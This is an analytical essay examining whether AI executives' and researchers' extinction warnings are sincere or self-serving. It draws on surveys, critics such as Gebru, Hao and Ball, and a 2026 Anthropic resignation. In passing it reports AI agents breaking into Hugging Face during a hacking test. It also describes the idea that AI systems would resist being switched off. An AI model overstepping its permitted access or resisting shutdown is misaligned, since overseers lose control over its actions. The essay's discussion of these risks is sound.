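Many people feared extinction from AI before AI companies had anything to sell, and anyone who says the companies made up the fear to sell their products has to explain this. Defenders of the warnings also point out that some of the people who give them don't work for an AI company, and that the heads of much larger technology companies mostly don't give them.

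### Warnings from before there was a product

Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for almost twenty years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and academics had been studying the fear for a decade. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, including some of the most cited authors in the field, for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level machines by 2040. As a group, the respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three.

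AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. OpenAI was less than a year old at the time of the first survey and sold nothing. If company publicity had created the fear, the estimate should have risen between the two surveys, as ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and executives started talking about extinction.

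Even with these early warnings, the companies could still be using a fear that other people invented. Ball mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, but he complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history" of stories about intelligent machines. The early warnings are better evidence that particular people are sincere, such as Musk and Legg, who voiced the fear years before they had a chatbot to sell.

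### People with no AI to sell

Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google from 2013, when it bought his small company, until May 2023. He had thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away. He changed his mind partly because thousands of copies of a digital network can pool what each of them learns, which human brains cannot do. He was 75 and has said that he also wanted to retire, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger researcher. But he has kept up the warnings since leaving, when he no longer had an employer's product to promote. Ball reports that in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

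Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, spent his career at the University of Montreal while many of his colleagues joined technology companies. He also co-founded a start-up, which he and his partners sold in 2020. He began to warn of extinction in 2023 and told the BBC that spring that he felt "lost" over his life's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk by prominent people, with Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10 to 20% and LeCun below 0.01%. LeCun was then the only one of the three who worked for a large AI company. But three people are too few to prove anything, and LeCun has technical reasons for his view.

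The exact numbers are unreliable. The same list puts Paul Christiano at 46%, but that was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. She is right, but someone can still sincerely believe an estimate that is only a guess.

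Several former employees of the companies have become more worried since they left. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

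Some people who worry that AI could cause extinction have been opponents of the industry. Lina Khan, who sued Amazon and Meta as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent" in 2023, and said she was being optimistic. The If Anyone Builds It website quotes her in a footnote. Its authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all, which someone trying to promote those companies would be unlikely to want.

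People with no AI to sell may still have something to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestselling book, and MIRI depends on donations. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn. Research institutions can have similar ties. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of the national security professionals it polled thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the highest risk they would accept in pushing to keep America's lead in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, supported the survey.

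A bigger difficulty is that Hinton's honesty is no evidence of Altman's. Hinton shows that someone who understands the technology very well can believe the warning without being paid to give it, but an executive who gives the same warning might still be pretending.

### The technology giants that play the danger down

In December 2024 the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely tested the marketing argument in The Obsolete Newsletter. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the industry, the heads of the biggest technology companies ought to be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, had grown about eightfold in two years. Lovely collected public statements by these companies' leaders and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's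 existence.

Most of the others played down the danger, as ordinary chief executives would. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and in late 2023 he said that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Mark Zuckerberg, who had once tried to talk Musk out of his warnings, said in April 2024 that nothing anyone would develop in the next year came close to posing such a risk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a writer for The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

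Senior people at both Microsoft and Google were divided, which strengthens Lovely's case. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Nadella did not. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. His superior at Google, Sundar Pichai, told CBS's *60 Minutes* only that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it, and the programme took him to mean fake images and disinformation. Scott and Nadella had the same company to promote, so what Microsoft stood to gain does not easily explain why one signed and the other did not.

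Lovely's comparison is limited because the companies were in different businesses. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large profits from older products and customers who wanted reassurance. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars from investors who were betting on what AI would become, so a warning that hurt Microsoft could have helped them. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI and could profit from its partner's alarming claims without making any itself. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, an idea Lovely traces to critics on the left and, more recently, to the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance. It is much weaker evidence against a charge aimed at two or three start-ups.

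Leaders of the tech giants have changed their positions since 2024, though not all in the same direction. When Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns but did not mention extinction. That autumn, Bezos said that investors had created a bubble in AI but that society would still gain enormously from the technology. Huang, who would gain more than almost anyone from successful advertising for AI, has become more hostile to the warnings. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, and that such stories did not help the industry.

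Microsoft has shifted towards caution. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that requires its AI models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around their rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A company that saw no danger of losing control of AI would hardly need such rules. But they fall far short of a public warning that everyone may die, and most of the executives who called for a slowdown that month had already warned of extinction.

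### How Altman's and Amodei's tone changed

Altman opened a blog post in February 2015 by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. That June, while planning OpenAI with Musk, he said in public that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" first.

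By 2023 Altman was choosing which audiences to warn about extinction. On 16 May he testified to a Senate committee about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, but left out extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015 and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. The hearing had been an excellent opportunity to raise extinction, whether he wanted to use the fear of it to influence lawmakers or thought everyone might die, and he passed it up.

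After that he became more cheerful. In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct" and expected the best world ever. His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. When a Fox News interviewer asked about AI telling humans that they were no longer in charge, he said things did not seem to be heading that way.

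Amodei's emphasis changed too. In 2023 The New York Times called Anthropic "the White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism". In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how good life could become if AI went well, partly because he knew he had a reputation as a doomer. Lovely considers Amodei more worried than any of the other executives except perhaps Musk, but thinks investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation had made talk of extinction a liability for both men. If so, the warnings were bad for business, and the executives who gave them earlier probably meant them.

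A reader of the EA Forum version wrote that Altman's record was consistent with "hyping X-risk in order to get funding and support for OpenAI" and then playing the risk down once that became more profitable. The reader doubted that this was true of most people who warn about AI. Lovely largely agreed that it could be true of Altman, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

On both accounts, Altman was following his interests by 2024, and they differ only on whether he was sincere at the beginning. He wrote the blog post before he approached Musk about a laboratory, when he had no AI to sell. *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and had persuaded other people of the same danger. But he may already have had a laboratory in mind, and a post that agreed with Musk would have helped him. Most likely, he believed the warning, found it useful, and talked about it less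 when it stopped being useful. He may also have become less worried because ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, although Lovely thinks this would be a poor reason to expect a superintelligence to do the same.

Since then the warnings have become grimmer again. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and in January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman backed him. According to TechRadar's *Why are US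 AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, several chief executives have "suddenly begun" to make such calls.

The return of the warnings counts against the view that the companies used the fear of extinction to raise money and then dropped it for good. Critics can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then considering stock market listings, so the fear had become useful again. But there were also new reasons to be afraid. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and according to the employees' statement, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) records Coxon's claim that executives were, if anything, hiding their fear from the press.

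An executive also risks little by calling for everyone to slow down if nobody expects the call to succeed. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The executives' statements in 2026 are better evidence that they thought the danger was worth talking about than that they would give anything up because of it.

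### What AI researchers tell surveys

Most AI researchers do not run a company, and many have never worked for one. AI Impacts ran its best-known survey of these researchers in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid those who took part. It received 2,778 responses and reported a response rate of 15%.

The survey worded its extinction question in three ways and gave each respondent one version at random. The simplest version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The mean was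 higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. News reports often described the median as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but the question also covered a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their fate.

When AI Impacts limited the question to the next hundred years, the median was again 5%. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The higher median makes little sense, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Researchers may have found the outcome easier to imagine when the question described how it would happen, but the figures are rough whatever the reason.

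Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased towards alarm, for example because worried people might have been more willing to answer. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. She also found that the median was 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that committed worriers produced the result, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

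*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found the same lack of familiarity in a smaller survey of 111 experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for MIRI's point that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

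AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. Meanwhile, a team at University College London published a larger survey with a different approach, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure matches the number who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

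They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, which they think hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of them may fear the same catastrophe. And 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

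These two surveys are compatible, because the same person could give both answers. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues show that few researchers regarded extinction as the main problem in 2024, but not that researchers thought it impossible.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is far less severe than extinction. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In November 2026, Sandle (2026)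 reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, though people can want that for many reasons other than the risk of extinction.

Researchers don't win customers by answering a questionnaire, but they have careers in AI, so they are not neutral either. Their grants and reputations depend partly on AI seeming important, and people who expect it to change the world are more likely to enter the field. But researchers might also play down the danger to keep regulators away or to avoid thinking badly of their own work, so it is unclear which way self-interest biases their answers.

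These surveys also reach very few of the people whose sincerity is in dispute. In the University College London sample, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the answers of thousands of researchers don't show what a few chief executives think. Grace does not treat the estimates as reliable forecasts, but she values them because people used to say that nobody working on AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show they were wrong.

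## The case that a sincere belief still serves the companies

Some critics accept that most of the people who warn of extinction mean what they say, but object to the belief's effects. In their view, it gives people who fear superintelligence a reason to build it themselves, and lets them pass for humanity's guardians while they do. Evidence of sincerity does not answer this charge, because these critics already accept it. They have to show that the belief has helped the companies, and at whose expense.

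### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. While writing a paper on the ideas behind AI, Gebru and Torres found that they could hardly mention an influential person without listing several overlapping movements. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Nick Bostrom alone had ties to seven. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

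The acronym begins with transhumanism, whose first organised followers were the extropians of the 1990s. Singularitarians expect the Singularity that gave the Summit its name. Modern cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer it. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres claim that these movements share origins as well as members. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, reports that they trace all seven through transhumanism to early 20th-century eugenicists, who tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Genetic engineering later seemed to offer improvements within a single generation, and AGI offered a mind superior to any human one. Gebru found the link more direct than she had expected. Her example is Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-wrote an early book on AGI in 2007 and who, by her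 account, wanted to create "post-humans that are not even human".

Jaiswal's list of the billionaires the paper connects with these ideas includes Musk, Thiel, Altman, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, whose money has paid for much of the work on AGI. Gebru and Torres call believers who expect AGI to bring paradise and those who expect it to kill everyone two sides of the same coin. They argue that a company can present AGI as a safety problem and then claim to be "safeguarding humanity's future, while simultaneously creating unsafe products". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

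They also argue, in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do anything, because nobody can list everything people might ask of it. A system with a specific purpose, by contrast, can be tested by checking whether it serves that purpose.

The engineering argument does not depend on whether eugenicists wrote about the future. MIRI similarly says that a system's good behaviour in training does not reveal its goals. The historical argument is weaker, because an idea's origins are poor evidence of how people use it now. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and nobody concludes from this that clinical trials serve eugenics. Gebru and Torres also give more recent evidence of prejudice, such as leading longtermists approvingly citing Charles Murray, who is known for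 his claims about race and IQ. That is a fair criticism of those writers, but it has little to do with whether fear of extinction helps AI companies.

### A label for people who disagree

Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that the label hides enormous disagreements. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI have the blood of the sick and starving on their hands. Brennan does see some use in the label. Just as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that both believed in elections, an outsider may notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to determine humanity's future. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Oliver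 Habryka of LessWrong has said that he has never met anyone who believes in cosmism, one of the seven.

The history of the AI companies only partly fits Gebru and Torres's account. As they would expect, Kurzweil influenced Legg, and Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit. But Hassabis never joined that crowd, and Thiel has turned against Yudkowsky.

In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her, more than ten years earlier, that Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and had said that people had to work on AI to save the world. The story is second-hand and does not make clear whether Thiel wanted AI to come safely or just soon. If a label covers both him and Yudkowsky, readers cannot use it to predict whether someone will fund an AI company or try to close it, which is the difference that matters most to the companies.

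### How the fear can help a company

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by a technology journalist, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take other people's data and labour, justify it with a mission to benefit humanity, and each say they must grow because a worse empire is growing. Hao describes those who expect abundance from AGI and those who expect extinction as rival camps within one faith, and she does not accuse the fearful camp of pretending. Both camps think whoever builds AGI will shape the future, which gives each a reason to want control of AGI.

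In his Jacobin essay, Richard Seymour cites Hao's book for the claim that Musk and other early backers of OpenAI constantly talked up the threat of extinction. He doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. He asks why anyone would keep building something they thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and answers that "the risk is the justification". By this reasoning, if conscientious people don't build AI with proper constraints, evil people will build it without them, so a greater danger is a stronger reason to hurry. Altman reasoned in the same way in his first email to Musk about an AI laboratory.

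Seymour also thinks the extinction argument mistakes a shorthand for a real cause. Researchers say that a language model has a "goal" when they mean that there is a regularity in its output, but in his view a model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. The argument, however, depends only on a system behaving as if it had goals. A chess program beats people without wanting to win, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 whether or not they had an inner life.

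Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and has done it so well that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". They imply that AI is dangerous because it is the product of their genius. Politicians and journalists have little practice in questioning technologists, so the companies' account of the danger goes mostly unchallenged. Ball also argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

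Not all wrong predictions support Ball's side, however. Hinton had expected machines smarter than people to take much longer. Ball's argument about the limits of expertise is stronger. A person can know a great deal about neural networks without having special knowledge of how governments respond to emergencies. Marcus, for instance, doubts that people who expect extinction understand war well enough to predict how machines would defeat humanity.

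In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, examines billionaires' plans for superintelligence, immortality and colonies in space, and finds the science behind them poor. He argues that these visions appeal to billionaires because they turn every problem into a technical one, offer endless growth and excuse the people who pursue them from ordinary limits. He groups Yudkowsky's fears with Kurzweil's hopes. Rapid progress in AI weakens Becker's case, which depends on superintelligence being a fantasy, but not Hao's, because a company can behave like an empire whether or not its technology works.

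Marcus thinks a decade of "Doomer" talk has, on balance, made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous. He estimates that the people who give the warnings have raised close to a billion dollars for their own work without producing a demonstrated solution to the central problem of alignment. He also says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after each warning, but he does not test whether the warnings cause the investment. He could have made a better case by citing the help that rationalists and effective altruists gave the companies in their early years.

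### Motivated reasoning

A belief can match a person's interests by coincidence, but critics who suspect more than that usually have in mind motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people cannot believe whatever suits them, because they also want to see themselves as reasonable. In her account, they look for a justification that would persuade an impartial observer, and their wishes affect which memories and arguments come to mind. This feels like ordinary thinking to the person doing it, so someone can reason this way and be completely sincere.

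An AI researcher who believes AI could kill everyone still has to conclude that they should keep building it. Motivated reasoning should distort that conclusion much more than the original belief, because the conclusion lets the researcher keep a fascinating and well-paid job. The belief that AI could kill everyone is miserable to hold, even if it flatters the researcher's sense of importance, as Ball suggests.

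Opinions divide in a way that fits this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI company, conclude from the danger that nobody should build superintelligence. Many people at the frontier companies also accept the danger but conclude that they should carry on, and Marcus finds it terrifying that so many of them have come up with justifications for doing so. In their 2017 message to Musk, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that money had influenced them.

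The same pattern could arise because people choose employers they agree with. Someone who thinks careful companies reduce the danger will apply to Anthropic, and someone who stops thinking so may resign, as Coxon did. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after they took the job. The transcript of Dario Amodei's 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky provides something close to this. Amodei voiced doubts about MIRI's approach there, eight years before he founded Anthropic, so the company's profits cannot explain those doubts, though they may make them harder for him to give up.

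Sceptics of the warnings have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a government would restrict if it took the warnings seriously, so he has a financial reason to doubt them.

### "Better us than them"

Believers who stay at the companies reply that it would achieve nothing for one company to stop by itself. They argue that if Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google, xAI and their Chinese competitors would carry on, and the world would lose whatever good Anthropic's caution does.

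An example with invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose the existing companies have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if one of them builds superintelligence first. A more careful company, whose own chance is 10%, enters the race and is as likely to finish first as all the others combined. The overall chance falls to 15%, so the careful company was right to enter. But if its entry makes everyone rush, raising its own chance to 18% and the others' to 28%, the overall chance rises to 23%. The world would then have been safer without the careful company, even though it is still the most careful one in the race.

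A founder who uses this argument has to estimate how careful the new company will be, how likely it is to win and how much it will speed up the others. These estimates require founders to judge their own character and influence, which few people do well. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI cannot all be the most careful company, although each could still be more careful than whoever would have taken its place.

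The argument also assumes that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse not to act. Each company that joins the race because others have joined also gives the next founder more evidence that it can't be stopped.

Many people who give the warnings, including MIRI's staff, answer that they want to stop everyone. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, notes that some industry leaders argued that September for legislation and treaties to impose a slowdown, though he suspects them of wanting rules that keep out new competitors. A company can consistently keep building while asking governments to stop both it and its rivals. If it means the request and would support a rule that bound it, it is not using the race as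 an excuse.

Fear of extinction serves the companies only when people also believe that these companies should be the ones to build AI. The fear can lead to other conclusions. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely treats the risks as real and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Someone who shares the fear but has no AI product can reasonably reach the conclusion in the title of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

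### The distraction claim

Many critics say that talk of extinction also draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the damage. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, said that vivid stories about AGI are easy to talk about but do not necessarily describe the greatest risk.

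Most people who make this claim do not explain how the distraction works. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is an exception. It points out that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to pay attention to. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also hinder other aims. For example, a limit on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

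The claim that extinction warnings distract from nearer dangers has also come from people whose employers might find it useful. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who has made this claim, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned in late 2023 against letting speculative dangers crowd out nearer ones.

Whether extinction is a distraction depends mostly on how likely it is. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but too improbable to be a global priority. They think people would have plenty of warning, because a machine would need humans until it had automated the whole economy. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in Nature against "doomsday" talk, rests on a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Richards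 and colleagues would be right if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, but the median AI researcher put it at 5% in 2023, and few people would ignore a disaster of this size at those odds.

### Testing the claim on the public

The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments on 10,800 different people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

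One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

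The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. If the distraction claim were true, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms, but in the first experiment they raised it slightly, by 0.18 points. The only real sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where ratings of the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by an insignificant 0.11 points.

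Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Someone who was really imagining the end of humanity would surely rate it as worse than biased software, so many participants may not have taken the existential outcomes literally.

The results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. In comments to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. But participants did not have to choose between dangers and could rate two of them nine out of ten, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings. The experiments also measured only the immediate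 effect of reading five headlines, and years of coverage might affect people differently.

Talk of extinction may distract the public less than campaigners fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Talk of extinction could still take up the attention of the few officials who write the rules.

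### Newsrooms, funders and governments

Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines about ChatGPT, which found that alarmist coverage often raised existential themes. But counting such headlines doesn't show what the newspapers would have printed instead, which might have been a story about biased software or one unrelated to AI.

In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. The fear of extinction was evidently not drawing that funder away from these organisations. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, and ChatGPT had made every AI issue more fashionable, so the grants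 might have been larger still without the talk of extinction.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already working on those harms. The summit is the better test of whether one danger displaces another, because a two-day event has a fixed number of sessions, while an executive order can be any length. But it was a single event, and one explicitly about safety. It would be more convincing to count legislative hearings on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and compare the change with that in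 places where extinction got less attention.

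## Whether private statements and personal sacrifices match the public warnings

People can warn in public that AI may kill everyone without believing it, but their private statements and personal sacrifices are harder to fake. Since 2024 several employees of AI companies have resigned over the danger. In September 2026 the resignation of one of them, a researcher, started a public argument about sincerity that drew in his colleagues, his former chief executive and several senators.

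### How a sacrifice can show belief

A costly signal is an act that shows belief because someone who did not hold the belief would find the sacrifice too great. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Even if a degree course teaches nothing useful, employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability, because less able people would find it too much trouble to earn.

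An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a warning requires personal sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI executive believes AI could cause extinction, and the executive then warns the public about it. If 90% of executives who believed in the danger would give such a warning, and 80% of those who did not would also give it because it requires no sacrifice and may bring publicity, the warning multiplies the odds of belief by 90/80, from 1:1 to 1.125:1. This raises the probability of belief from 50% to about 53%.

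Now suppose the executive gives up most of his fortune so that he can speak freely about the danger. If 10% of the believers who give warnings would do this, but only 1% of the pretenders, the odds rise tenfold, to 11.25 to 1, a probability of belief of about 92%. If he keeps his fortune, the odds fall only slightly, to about 1.02 to 1, a probability of 51%, because 90% of the believers and 99% of the pretenders would have kept theirs. So if few believers would make the sacrifice, keeping the money is weak evidence against belief, even though giving it up can be strong evidence for it.

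Resignations are hard to interpret because people also leave well-paid jobs after quarrelling with their managers, to seek fame or to take a better offer. An observer has to ask what the person lost overall, and whether someone who didn't believe in the danger might have accepted the same loss.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

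Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He said he was leaving the industry altogether. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes a post in which he distinguished between his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

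In another post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives and senior researchers, if anything, chose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

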